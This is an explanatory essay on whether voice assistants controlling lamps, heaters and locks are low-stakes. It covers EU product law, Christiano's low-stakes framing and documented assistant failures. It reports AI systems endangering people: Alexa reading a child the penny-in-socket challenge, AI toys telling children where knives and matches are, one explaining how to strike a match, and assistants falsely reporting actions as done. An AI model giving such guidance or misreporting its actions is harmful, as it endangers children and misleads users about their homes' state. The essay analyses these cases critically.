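# Are Voice Assistants That Control Physical Devices Low-Stakes?

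## How a spoken request becomes a device action

A voice assistant is a program that answers or acts on spoken requests. Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri are the best known. They run on phones, in cars and on smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with microphones and an internet connection. People ask them for music, timers, the weather and help with homework. An assistant can also perform a *device action*, which is a change to the state of a physical device, such as switching on a lamp, unlocking a door or starting a heater.

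Using AI to control devices by voice is generally considered harmless because the actions happen in private and most are small. Whether it is harmless depends partly on the steps between the spoken request and the action, which involve more than most users have reason to think about.

### From voice to lamp

A spoken request starts with a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", followed by a command, such as "turn on the lights". A small program on the speaker compares incoming sound with the pattern of the wake word and discards anything that doesn't match. When it finds a match, the speaker records what follows and usually sends the recording to the company's servers, where speech recognition turns it into text.

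The assistant then has to turn the text into an instruction. It first works out what the person wants, which here is to turn something on. Since "the lights" doesn't name a specific device, it then has to find the right entries in the household's list of connected devices, often based on which room the speaker is in.

Google then sends a short message to the lamp maker's server, which passes the order on. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies whose products work with Google Assistant, shows the message for this exact request. The message contains a long identification number for the request, an instruction to execute a command, the device's number ("123"), and the command "OnOff" with "on" set to true. The message does not include what the person said or which member of the household said it.

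The lamp comes on, and the maker's service replies with the same identification number, the status "SUCCESS" and confirmation that device 123 is on and online. The assistant then says that it is turning on three lights. Google's sample message names only one device, so the "three" is presumably a mistake in the guide, but it shows that the spoken sentence is separate from the state of the lamp. The assistant does not check the lamp directly and relies on the maker's reply, which varies in detail. In Google's example of unlocking a door, the reply includes whether the lock has jammed, while in an example of dimming a light, it contains only "SUCCESS".

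Some commands now skip the maker's servers. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* that in October 2026 Google began to let its home hubs control Philips Hue lights directly over Matter, a shared standard for home devices. Amazon (2026) has also built a hub into its newest Echo Dot speaker, along with a chip that filters out background noise. These changes shorten the path, but the steps still happen in the same order, and each has its typical mistake.

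| Step | Typical mistake |
|---|---|
| Wake word detection | The device wakes although nobody said the wake word to it (a *false activation*), or misses a real one |
| Speech recognition | The text contains words that the person did not say |
| Interpretation | The words are right but the meaning is wrong |
| Choice of device | The right action happens in the wrong room |
| Command to the maker's service | The message gets lost or arrives late |
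| Change of state | The lamp has no power at the wall, or the lock jams halfway |
| Spoken report | The assistant announces an action that never happened (a *false success report*) |

A mistake at any of the first four steps can still produce a valid message, unless the device misses the wake word. If the assistant mishears a remark as "turn on the lights", device 123 receives the same few lines of code as it would after a real request. The lamp cannot detect the mistake, so it turns on, and the reply is "SUCCESS".

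### Fixed commands and free speech

For most of their history, assistants interpreted requests by matching them to phrases that developers had prepared, such as "turn on" followed by the name of a device. Each phrase triggered a fixed command. If a request matched none of the phrases, the assistant responded with an apology.

The assistants that Amazon, Google and Apple now sell instead use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, and in doing so learns a good deal about what people mean. In the usual design, the model receives the transcribed request, a description of the household's devices and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to do things like switch a light or set a thermostat. The model picks the tool and fills in the details. The message that reaches the lamp can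 be the same as before, so the change is almost entirely in the two middle steps, interpreting the request and choosing the device.

Alexa+, the language-model version of Alexa, lets users control home devices in everyday language. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) reports that the old Alexa needed "almost-robotic" commands such as "turn on the kitchen sink light", while Alexa+ understood "the light over the sink". When the reviewer remarked that it was really damp in the bathroom, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. He could also give orders for the lights, thermostat and blinds in a single request, whereas before he had to say "Alexa" before each one. Amazon's help page *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* tells customers that they need not memorise commands or device names, and that Alexa+ will adjust the lighting in response to a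 statement such as "It's dark in this room".

Automations have also become easier to set up. An Alexa routine is a standing instruction that runs automatically when something happens. Customers used to build routines in the app by filling in "if" and "then" fields. The Consumer Reports reviewer instead asked Alexa+ to turn on his backyard lights if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night. Alexa+ chose the hours itself, creating a routine that runs every day between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and he was pleased with it.

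Loosely worded requests leave details for the assistant to fill in. "It's dark in this room" does not specify which lamps should come on or how bright they should be. An assistant with fixed commands would have apologized and left the room dark, while one that uses a language model guesses what the user wants and acts on the guess. Using a language model therefore reduces the number of failures, but it also replaces some refusals with actions, and some of those actions will be wrong.

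The other loss is consistency. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of its output, and commercial systems often choose at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely option. The output also depends on the rest of the conversation, so the same words can lead to different results on different days. According to Tangermann's *Amazon's New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, objected that people who control a home by voice want predictability and that language models are not built to provide it.

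Engineers can limit this, for example by sending simple commands through a fixed route and only the rest to the model. The older systems, though predictable in principle, were not always reliable either. The Consumer Reports reviewer found the old Alexa so buggy in its later years that he had started moving his whole home to other systems.

### What reviewers found

Early testers of Alexa+ had trouble with ordinary requests. Pattison Tuohy liked being able to lock doors and adjust the thermostat in her own words, but many of her requests took up to 15 seconds. She could not get the assistant to control her bathroom fan properly, although the Consumer Reports reviewer could start the same kind of device by remarking on the damp. It also told her that it could not make coffee, although she had connected a coffee maker to it. Kevin Roose, who co-hosts the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, told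 listeners that he got no response to "cancel the alarm", a command he estimated he had given a thousand times. Alongside these complaints, Tangermann quoted Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's AI team, who had said before the launch that hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, "have to be close to zero".

Consumer Reports gave a more favourable review after a few months with the assistant. Its reviewer called Alexa+ much better than its predecessor, especially at understanding his five-year-old son, whom the old assistant had regularly failed to understand because of his pauses and repeated words. The faults he met were more odd than frequent. For weeks Alexa+ did not recognise a motorised kitchen curtain he had added to the app, and then one day it did. It ordered an Uber with the wrong pick-up and destination addresses, yet gave his home address correctly when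 asked. It found a saved recipe at once, but two weeks later it did not recognise what he was referring to until he prompted it further.

Google's assistant had similar problems a year later. In autumn 2025, Google had started replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home, its language-model assistant for speakers and displays. Steele (2026) writes in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* that customers met the change "mostly with grievances". Some of the faults affected very basic requests. Until an update in October 2026, Gemini could recognize the word "stop" correctly but take it to mean that the conversation was over, and leave the alarm or timer running. Oberoi lists this among the repairs.

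In November Google fixed rare cases in which sleep timers "weren't actually being set" (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*). The same update made Gemini refuse fewer complex commands and let it ask a follow-up question when several devices match a request. That last change seems valuable because Gemini can now ask in the cases where a guess is most likely to send an action to the wrong device. Later that month Google finished rolling out faster handling of common smart-home commands and fixed further bugs in follow-up requests (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*).

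User reactions have improved since then. Steele describes a Reddit user who had expected the worst but was impressed by how quickly the lights now respond. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) reports that moving his entire household over was rocky at first but that Gemini worked dramatically better after the late-November updates, even on old speakers, although one cheap smart plug stopped working altogether. The switch is irreversible and applies to the whole account, so a household that loses a device this way cannot go back to the assistant that worked with it.

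This evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of homes, a podcast, a Reddit thread and Google's own release notes, which list faults but not how often they occur. It does support the modest conclusion that language-model assistants arrived with failures in tasks their predecessors had done for years, and that the companies had fixed many of these failures by the end of 2026. Controlled tests are needed to measure how often the assistants still go wrong.

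### What is in use in late 2026

Alexa+ has been rolling out since March 2025. It is now free for all Amazon Prime members on Echo speakers and displays, tablets, the app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Amazon has also opened early access in India and, since October 2026, in Japan.

Gemini for Home is optional for owners of Google speakers until August 2, 2027, when Google will retire Google Assistant on home devices, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Gemini for Home runs even on the original Google Home speaker. Support for speakers from other manufacturers is less consistent. Grush's JBL display stayed on a reduced version of the old assistant, which still controlled his devices but understood less of everything else.

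Apple was the last to release a rebuilt assistant. Siri AI arrived on iPhones with iOS 27 in September 2026, and the technology writer David Pogue was impressed after trying 125 requests, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. In November, Apple started selling HomeView, a $299 display for controlling home devices by voice or touch (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Unveils HomeView*). Siri AI reached the HomePod mini 2 speaker in early December, so far only in test software (Morgan, 2026, *Apple's HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI*).

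Cars also have voice assistants, either the carmaker's own or the one on the driver's phone. Drivers use them for messages, calls and navigation, and in many models to control the cabin temperature, seat heating or windows.

At home, voice assistants can control lights, plugs, fans, thermostats, air conditioners, blinds, curtains and coffee makers, as well as connected ovens and heaters. Google's guide adds cameras, alarm systems, routers, locks, garage doors, gates and windows, with a PIN required for the more sensitive actions. Speech is no longer the only way to control these devices. Keverenge reports that Google has begun to let customers' other AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, create and change household automations.

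It is hard to tell how many people control devices by voice. Amazon says its "new Alexa experiences" have hundreds of millions of users. But *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, alone had more than 400 million users in a year, so Amazon's figure probably includes many people who have never asked Alexa to turn on a light.

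At a press event in October 2026, the head of Amazon Japan's Echo and smart-home business said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan over the previous year (楽しいニュース.com, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). That is about 7 million a day. If one in a thousand went wrong, there would be about 7,000 mistaken actions a day, most of them presumably minor, such as turning on a lamp in the wrong room.

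## What "low-stakes" means and why device control is thought to qualify

"Low-stakes" has several meanings, and a voice assistant can be low-stakes in one sense but not in another. Most people would call it low-stakes if thousands of lamps came on in the wrong rooms every day, because that would be only a nuisance. In product safety, the stakes combine the severity of a possible harm with its probability. In research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, Paul Christiano has used "low-stakes" for settings in which any small number of decisions matters little. Lawmakers sort products into risk classes, and a product's class determines its stakes in law.

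### Severity and probability

Safety engineers rate a hazard by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines risk in the same way. A hazard can therefore rate low either because the harm would be minor or because it is unlikely. A lamp that comes on by mistake every week is low-risk because it hurts nobody. Commercial flights are also low-risk, but only because crashes are extremely rare, and few people would call landing an airliner low-stakes. In everyday speech, "low-stakes" mostly means that the possible harm is minor.

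Home assistants can control both lamps and space heaters. Turning on a lamp is low-stakes because a lamp can do little harm. A space heater can start a fire, so turning one on is low-stakes only if something nearly always prevents that, such as a person in the room or a cut-off inside the heater. Anyone who calls the heater low-stakes needs evidence that these safeguards work.

### Errors that retraining can correct

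Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a setting low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Individual decisions matter less than the system's average behavior over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts making mistakes, they can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

Christiano also gives a formal version, in which an AI system makes T decisions in a row. Here ρ is the most that any one decision can change the expected value of the future, assuming the system behaves well from then on, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can train the system on what has just happened. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a fixed multiple of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average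 loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions, falling to a tenth after a hundred times as many.

This is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The mathematical support is also limited, because the bound holds for a simple class of learning problems and Christiano argues only informally that neural networks would come close to it.

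Christiano wrote about AI in general and used the low-stakes case to isolate one part of the alignment problem, not to argue that any particular product is low-stakes. The formula is still useful for thinking about a home. Because ρ is a maximum, not an average, a household with forty smart bulbs and one space heater has the same ρ as the heater alone, however rarely anyone turns it on by voice.

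The delay k can also be long. If the "stop" fault that left alarms ringing in Gemini for Home dates from the launch, Google took about a year to correct it. At the rate Amazon reported for Japan, about 50 million device actions would occur during even a week's delay. This hardly matters for lamps, but when a device can start a fire, retraining improves average performance without undoing the harm to a household that has already had one.

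Christiano also does not regard low-stakes settings as safe by definition. He argues that AI could cause huge trouble if people did not understand what it was doing, even in a world where any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. A much smaller household example would be an automation that runs the heating slightly too long every night, which goes unnoticed until someone questions the bill.

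### Home assistants under the Cyber Resilience Act

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A product's category determines what its maker has to do before selling it. The large majority of products are in a default category, and their makers certify the products themselves. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives a connected coffee machine as an example. The higher categories are "important" products, which are divided into two classes, and a short list of "critical" products. Home assistants and smart locks are both important products of class I.

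*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (European Commission, 2025) describes a "smart home general purpose virtual assistant" as a product that communicates over the public internet and processes spoken or written requests in natural language. In response, it gives access to other services or can "control the functions of connected devices in residential settings". The category includes standalone assistants and smart speakers with a built-in assistant. A separate category covers products that protect people's physical security at home and that other systems can control remotely, including smart locks, alarms, cameras and baby monitors.

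A product's core function decides its category. The European Commission notes that a smartphone does not generally count as a password manager just because it contains one. By the same reasoning, a phone presumably does not count as a home assistant just because it has Siri.

A product is important if exploiting a weakness in it could have severe consequences. In the preamble, the European Union mentions products that could endanger their users' health or safety, such as smart locks, and products that could disrupt or control many other devices. Home assistants presumably qualify because they control other devices.

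Makers of class I products have to meet the same basic requirements as other makers but prove it by a stricter procedure. They can still assess their own products if they fully apply recognised European standards. Otherwise an outside body must do the assessment, as it must for all class II products, such as firewalls.

Some of these duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Makers must now report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's page on the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The Act takes full effect in December 2027 (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*).

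All of this concerns security. If an assistant mishears "bedroom" as "bathroom", the maker has nothing to report because nobody has exploited a vulnerability. Risks of that kind fall under other EU safety laws or, where no specific law applies, the general product safety rules. The list of important products also omits connected space heaters, although a heater can do more direct harm than the speaker that controls it. The "important" label therefore reflects what an attacker could do through a home assistant, not how dangerous the assistant's own mistakes are.

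### Who pays when a mistake causes harm

The European Union's rules on who has to pay when an ordinary mistake injures someone are about to change. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, applies to products first put on the market from 9 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by a day. Speakers put on the market before then generally remain under the previous rules, which date from 1985.

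As before, makers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the device or on a company's servers. It does not count information as a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example.

The preamble lists voice assistants that let people control products as an example of a "related service". Such a service counts as a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control. A company that sells a heater with its own voice service would therefore be liable for both.

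The situation is less clear when the heater and the assistant come from different companies. A manufacturer does not take on responsibility for an assistant just by making a connection technically possible. The lamp maker in Google's guide does somewhat more, since it runs a server that accepts Google's commands, and it is not obvious whether this makes it responsible for the assistant.

The injured person might instead seek compensation from the company behind the assistant. But the directive covers software supplied over the internet, not services as such. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* identifies the line between the two as a key issue that the Court of Justice may have to settle.

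Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how other connected products can foreseeably affect it, and whether it can learn or acquire new features after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Foreseeable use includes the way children behave, and a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by putting a warning in the manual.

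Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. That would be hard for a family trying to explain why a language model turned on their heater. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The maker can rebut the presumption. Compensation covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a privacy violation or financial loss alone.

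A software update can legally turn an existing product into a new one if it changes the product's original performance or purpose in a way that the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also increases the risk. Google will retire Google Assistant on home devices in August 2027, after the directive takes effect. Courts will have to decide whether replacing it with Gemini on an old speaker is such a change.

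### Where the AI Act places home assistants

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties for permitted uses on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a physical product can be high-risk if it is a safety component of that product. The EU narrowed this criterion in an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only to assist users or optimise performance have no safety function.

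According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a summary of the political agreement behind the amendment, products whose AI only assists users are not automatically subject to high-risk duties as long as a malfunction would not endanger health or safety. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the duties for high-risk AI in products apply from 2 August 2028, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives the same date for the narrower definition.

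A home assistant sold for comfort and convenience is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, which classifies it largely by what its maker intends it for. The same speaker can still be an "important" product under the Cyber Resilience Act, where the classification depends on what an attacker could do with it.

### Who holds the view

The closest thing to a published statement that device control at home is low-stakes comes from commentary on the EU's AI Act. In May 2026 the European Commission released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* for comment. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, concludes from them that most consumer smart-home appliances will fall outside the high-risk category where their purpose is convenience, comfort or efficiency. The classification also depends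 on what a failure would lead to, which is reasonable in a law but leaves open how much harm a failing home assistant can do.

Companies design voice assistants, and reviewers judge them, on the assumption that controlling devices by voice is harmless, though nobody seems to have defended that claim in full. Alexa+, for example, acts on a guess when someone remarks that a room is dark, which is good design only if a wrong guess does little harm. Reviewers mostly assess the assistants by speed and convenience, and treat a misunderstood command as an annoyance.

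The companies seem to treat most device actions as low-stakes and a few as needing extra protection. Google requires a PIN for the more sensitive actions, and Rohit Prasad wanted hallucinations in Alexa+ to be close to zero. This view is more plausible than the claim that all device actions are low-stakes, but it also needs an argument.

### The argument in its strongest form

Someone who wanted to defend the assumption could argue as follows:

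1. The actions are small. Most of them switch a light, change a temperature by a few degrees or start a fan.
2. People notice mistakes and undo them, usually with a few words.
3. Only the household gives commands, and only the household bears the results.
4. Mistakes in different homes are unrelated, so they do not add up to a large accident.
5. Devices refuse dangerous commands by themselves, whoever or whatever sends them.

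Therefore, controlling physical devices by voice is low-stakes.

Some actions, such as turning on an oven or unlocking the front door at night, are not small, so the argument would be weak if every premise had to hold for every action. In the stronger version, when one premise fails, the others still limit the risk. A mistake with an oven causes a fire only if the assistant turns it on unasked, something flammable is in or on it, nobody notices in time, and the oven's own limits fail. Each of these is uncommon, and the combination should be very rare. In Christiano's terms, small actions and built-in limits keep ρ low, while a user who sees the mistake can correct it long before the developer does.

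The third premise also supports a moral argument that outsiders have less reason to interfere if the buyers alone bear the consequences. A family that buys a smart speaker has accepted that it will occasionally turn on the wrong lamp in return for the convenience, much as people accept the risks of their own cooking. When a bank uses AI to reject a loan, however, the person it harms did not choose the system and may not even know about it.

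The fourth premise explains why many small mistakes need not be alarming. One person mumbles, another has a noisy kitchen, and a third gives two lamps similar names. The resulting errors are scattered across millions of homes and happen at different times, so no single event hurts many people.

A defender can also argue that it is unfair to compare an assistant with a perfectly run home, because people without assistants leave ovens on and forget to lock the door. Someone who can check the lock from bed, or tell the assistant to turn everything off on the way out, may be safer than before.

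The argument's weak point is that the protections may not fail independently. If the house is empty, nobody is there to hear the heater switch on or move the laundry drying next to it. A faulty update can cause the same mistake in many homes at once, which undermines the fourth premise. If a device's limits are themselves software, an update can weaken those too. The chance of several protections failing together may then be much higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

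### Usage and recorded injuries

The requests people make support the first premise. Ammari, Kaye, Tsai and colleagues analysed logs from 82 Alexa devices (193,665 commands) and 88 Google Home devices (65,499 commands) in *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019). The most common uses were music, search and the control of connected devices. Playing a song or looking something up changes nothing in the home beyond the speaker. But the logs predate language-model assistants, and the category of connected devices includes heaters as well as light bulbs.

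The injury record also seems to support the view that device control is low-stakes. People make billions of device-control requests a year, yet few if any published reports link an injury to a device action that an assistant took by mistake. If assistants regularly caused fires, insurers and fire services would probably have noticed by now.

Suppose that none of the 2.6 billion device actions Amazon counted in Japan in a year injured anyone, and that any injury would have become known. If an event never occurs in a large number of independent trials, its true rate is at most three divided by the number of trials, with 95 per cent confidence. The injury rate would therefore be at most about one per 870 million actions, which almost anyone would call low-stakes.

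But investigators would probably not trace every injury to the assistant. A fire investigator who finds a burnt heater can establish that it was on, but may have no reason to ask whether a smart speaker turned it on. The heater's records might not help, because the command in Google's guide includes neither the spoken words nor who said them. The company behind the assistant may have a log of the request, but outsiders rarely see such logs. The new reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act will not solve this, because it covers security problems and not commands that the assistant misunderstands.

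The overall figure also does not separate devices by type. If one action in ten thousand involved a heater, the Japanese total would include 260,000 heater actions. A year without injuries would then show only that the injury rate for heaters is below about one in 87,000 actions, a much weaker assurance about the devices for which people need one. Amazon has not published the breakdown, so the share of heaters could be higher or lower.

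Most of the record also comes from assistants with fixed commands. The record for assistants that guess what people want is less than two years old.

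## How action errors differ from informational errors

Recorded injuries from device actions are hard to find, but several cases of voice assistants saying dangerous things are well documented. Although the same speaker can give bad advice about a heater and turn the heater on, the two kinds of error do harm in different ways, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

### Definitions

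An *action error* occurs when the assistant operates a device in a way that nobody entitled to ask for it wanted, or fails to carry out an action that someone asked for. Turning on a heater after mishearing a remark about the weather is an action error, and so is leaving the front door unlocked after a request to lock it. An action error can also occur without a malfunction, as when a stranger shouts through the letterbox and the assistant correctly understands the request and opens the garage, because the stranger had no right to ask. An assistant that heats the living room to 27 degrees at its owner's request has made no error, even if the request was foolish.

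An *informational error* occurs when the assistant says something false or dangerous, and it does harm only if a person believes it or acts on it. The definition includes dangerous statements because true statements can also hurt people. For example, telling a three-year-old where the knives are kept is an informational error even if the directions are accurate.

| | Action error | Informational error |
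|---|---|---|
| Human judgement before harm | The device acts without it, though someone may step in afterwards | The listener has to believe the statement or act on it |
| Speed | The device usually changes within seconds, but the harm may take hours | Nothing happens until someone acts |
| Undoing it | The device is usually easy to switch back, but the damage may be permanent | A correction helps until the listener has acted |
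| Who bears the harm | Anyone near the device, including people who heard nothing | Usually the listener or someone in the listener's care |
| Doing nothing | Can be the error | Falls outside the definition, though missing advice can also cost a life |

The biggest difference is that people can doubt bad advice, look it up or ignore it before they act. A lamp or heater carries out a mistaken command without that check, so people can intervene only after the device has acted, and only if they notice.

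Action errors and informational errors do not differ cleanly in how fast they cause harm. An unlocked door does no harm until someone tries to open it, and a heater may take an hour to set fire to a curtain. But a driver whose assistant switches off the headlights at night has only a second or two to react. Bad advice can also cause harm within seconds if the listener follows it at once.

The two kinds of error also differ when the assistant does nothing. Someone who gets no answer to a medical question knows it and can call a doctor, but someone who asks the assistant to lock the door may go to bed believing it is locked, especially if the assistant says so.

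### The penny challenge

A case from December 2021 is hard to classify as an action error or an informational error because the assistant operated no device, yet the danger was physical and immediate. According to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*, a girl and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, had been doing physical challenges from a teacher on YouTube. When the girl asked Alexa for a "challenge to do", it told her to plug a phone charger about halfway into a wall outlet and then "touch a penny to the exposed prongs".

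A coin across live prongs can cause an electric shock or start a fire. Michael Clusker, the manager of an English fire station, warned in 2020 that people could lose fingers, hands or arms this way.

Alexa found the instructions on the web and said so, naming the site, ourcommunitynow.com. The site said the text came from its January 2020 article warning parents about the challenge, The Jerusalem Post reported. Alexa read out only the instructions. It left out the article's headline, which was a warning to parents, and the sentence after the instructions, which was about the resulting sparks, according to Arab News.

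Amazon did not explain why its search chose that passage, but the likely reason is that the wording resembled the girl's request. She had asked for a challenge, and the passage began with "The challenge is simple", followed by short instructions. A program that looks for similar text would probably rank it highly, and could do so without detecting whether the article recommends the activity or condemns it. Alexa quoted the site word for word but conveyed the opposite of what its author meant.

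HotHardware's *Amazon Alexa Shockingly Issues Potentially Lethal Challenge To A 10-Year-Old* quotes a post in which Livdahl said she was "right there". She yelled "No, Alexa, no!" and later said her daughter was too smart to do something like that. Afterwards, she talked to her daughter again about checking things before trusting them.

Amazon said it had fixed the error as soon as it learned of it and had updated Alexa to stop it from recommending such an activity. One advantage with informational errors is that a company can block a bad answer on every speaker at once, before most customers have heard it. But blocking one answer does not change how the assistant chooses its passages. Amazon did not describe its fix, so it is not known whether the company changed that too.

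By the definitions above, this was an informational error, because the girl would have had to plug in the charger and pick up the coin herself. In other respects it was closer to an action error. The shock would have come within seconds, nobody could have undone it, and a fire could have hurt everyone in the house. The safeguards were the girl's judgement and her mother's presence. Livdahl was confident in her daughter, but a different ten-year-old, alone in the room, might have tried it.

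### Medical questions in 2018

Adults are not always a strong barrier either. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018), 54 adults put medical problems to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in a laboratory. Each participant received two medication problems and one emergency for each assistant. In one problem, the participant had a headache and wanted to know what to take, but was allergic to nuts, had asthma and was on a blood thinner. In another, a friend at dinner had trouble breathing and her face looked puffy.

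Participants read the problem, handed back the description and questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. They then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each decision could cause, on a scale from no harm to death.

The researchers had complete data for 394 tasks. In 226 of them, the participant gave up or ran out of time without choosing an action. Of the 168 decisions participants made, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death.

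| Assistant | Tasks | No decision | Potentially harmful decisions | Potentially fatal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 129 | 29 | 27 | 18 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 | 20 | 7 |
| Alexa | 136 | 125 | 2 | 2 |

Alexa led to the fewest dangerous decisions mainly because it rarely gave a usable answer. Only 11 of its tasks ended in a decision, too few to tell whether its answers were safer than Siri's. The study did not count a missing answer as harm, although in a real emergency the delay could matter.

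Participants trusted Siri most, giving it a median score of 6 out of 7, compared with 1 for Alexa. In interviews, they said this was because Siri displayed their question and let them choose among several websites. That is a sensible reason to trust it, but Siri also led to more potentially fatal decisions than any other assistant. Participants judged each assistant by how well it seemed to understand them, which is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is safe.

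Participants also introduced mistakes. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 harmful cases in detail and blamed the assistant alone for 13, the participant alone for 20 and both for 11. One participant described seeing an elderly man grab his chest and fall. Siri misheard, so the participant simplified the question to what to do if "a guy falls down", leaving out the chest pain that pointed to a likely heart attack. Siri returned advice about falls, and the participant planned to talk to the man, keep him still and treat any bleeding.

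Another participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the participant took to mean that drinking was fine until ten. Alcohol and opioids together can stop a person's breathing. An unwanted alarm is among the most minor action errors, and this one was dangerous only because the participant read it as medical advice.

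Nobody in the study took any drugs, and the ratings were based on the worst case. The researchers also acknowledged that they had written tasks beyond the assistants' abilities. Language-model assistants understand such questions far better, so the percentages are out of date. The findings about people will probably hold up longer. Almost all participants had adequate health literacy, yet many settled on a dangerous plan after a minute or two of conversation.

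### Toys that talk to children

More recent evidence on spoken AI and children comes from AI toys, which are stuffed animals or small robots with a language-model chatbot inside. They generally don't control anything else in the home, so their errors are nearly all informational. Their listeners can be as young as three, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people's use of technology, says children that age cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people.

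Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four such toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They asked three of the toys about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags; the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. The Grok rocket from the company Curio declined most of these questions, though it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. The Miko 3 robot, with the user's age set to five, told them where to find plastic bags and matches. The Kumma teddy bear said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

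Kumma could run on several language models. With one of them, it said that matches were for grown-ups, explained step by step how to strike one, and then warned never to play with them alone. Unlike Alexa in the penny case, Kumma included a warning, but a small child may remember the instructions better.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that OpenAI, whose model Kumma used by default, suspended the bear's maker that month. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that when PIRG tested seven toys a year later, Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Other toys did worse. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, told a researcher where people keep plastic bags, then went beyond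 answering the question by suggesting a search, saying, "Let's try checking those spots."

In both years, safeguards weakened as conversations went on. This matters more for a toy than for a kitchen speaker because the toy is meant to keep a child talking.

The testers were adults looking for faults, and some pressed hard, so their results show what the toys can say but not how often a child would hear it. Common Sense Media assessed three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and found 27 per cent of the outputs inappropriate for children. That figure includes mature topics as well as physical dangers, so the share that could get a child hurt is presumably much smaller. The group advised parents to avoid AI toys for children under five and to use "extreme caution" up to age 13, according to Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

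Some errors started with speech recognition. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as the name of a violent video game and began talking about it. In November 2026, a BBC reporter asked a plush toy sold for three-year-olds to define "sexual". The toy apparently misheard her, said it could not help with killing and told her to call emergency services (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). Because the toy could only talk, the error produced only an upsetting reply. If an assistant controls locks and heaters, the same kind of mishearing can make it operate one of them.

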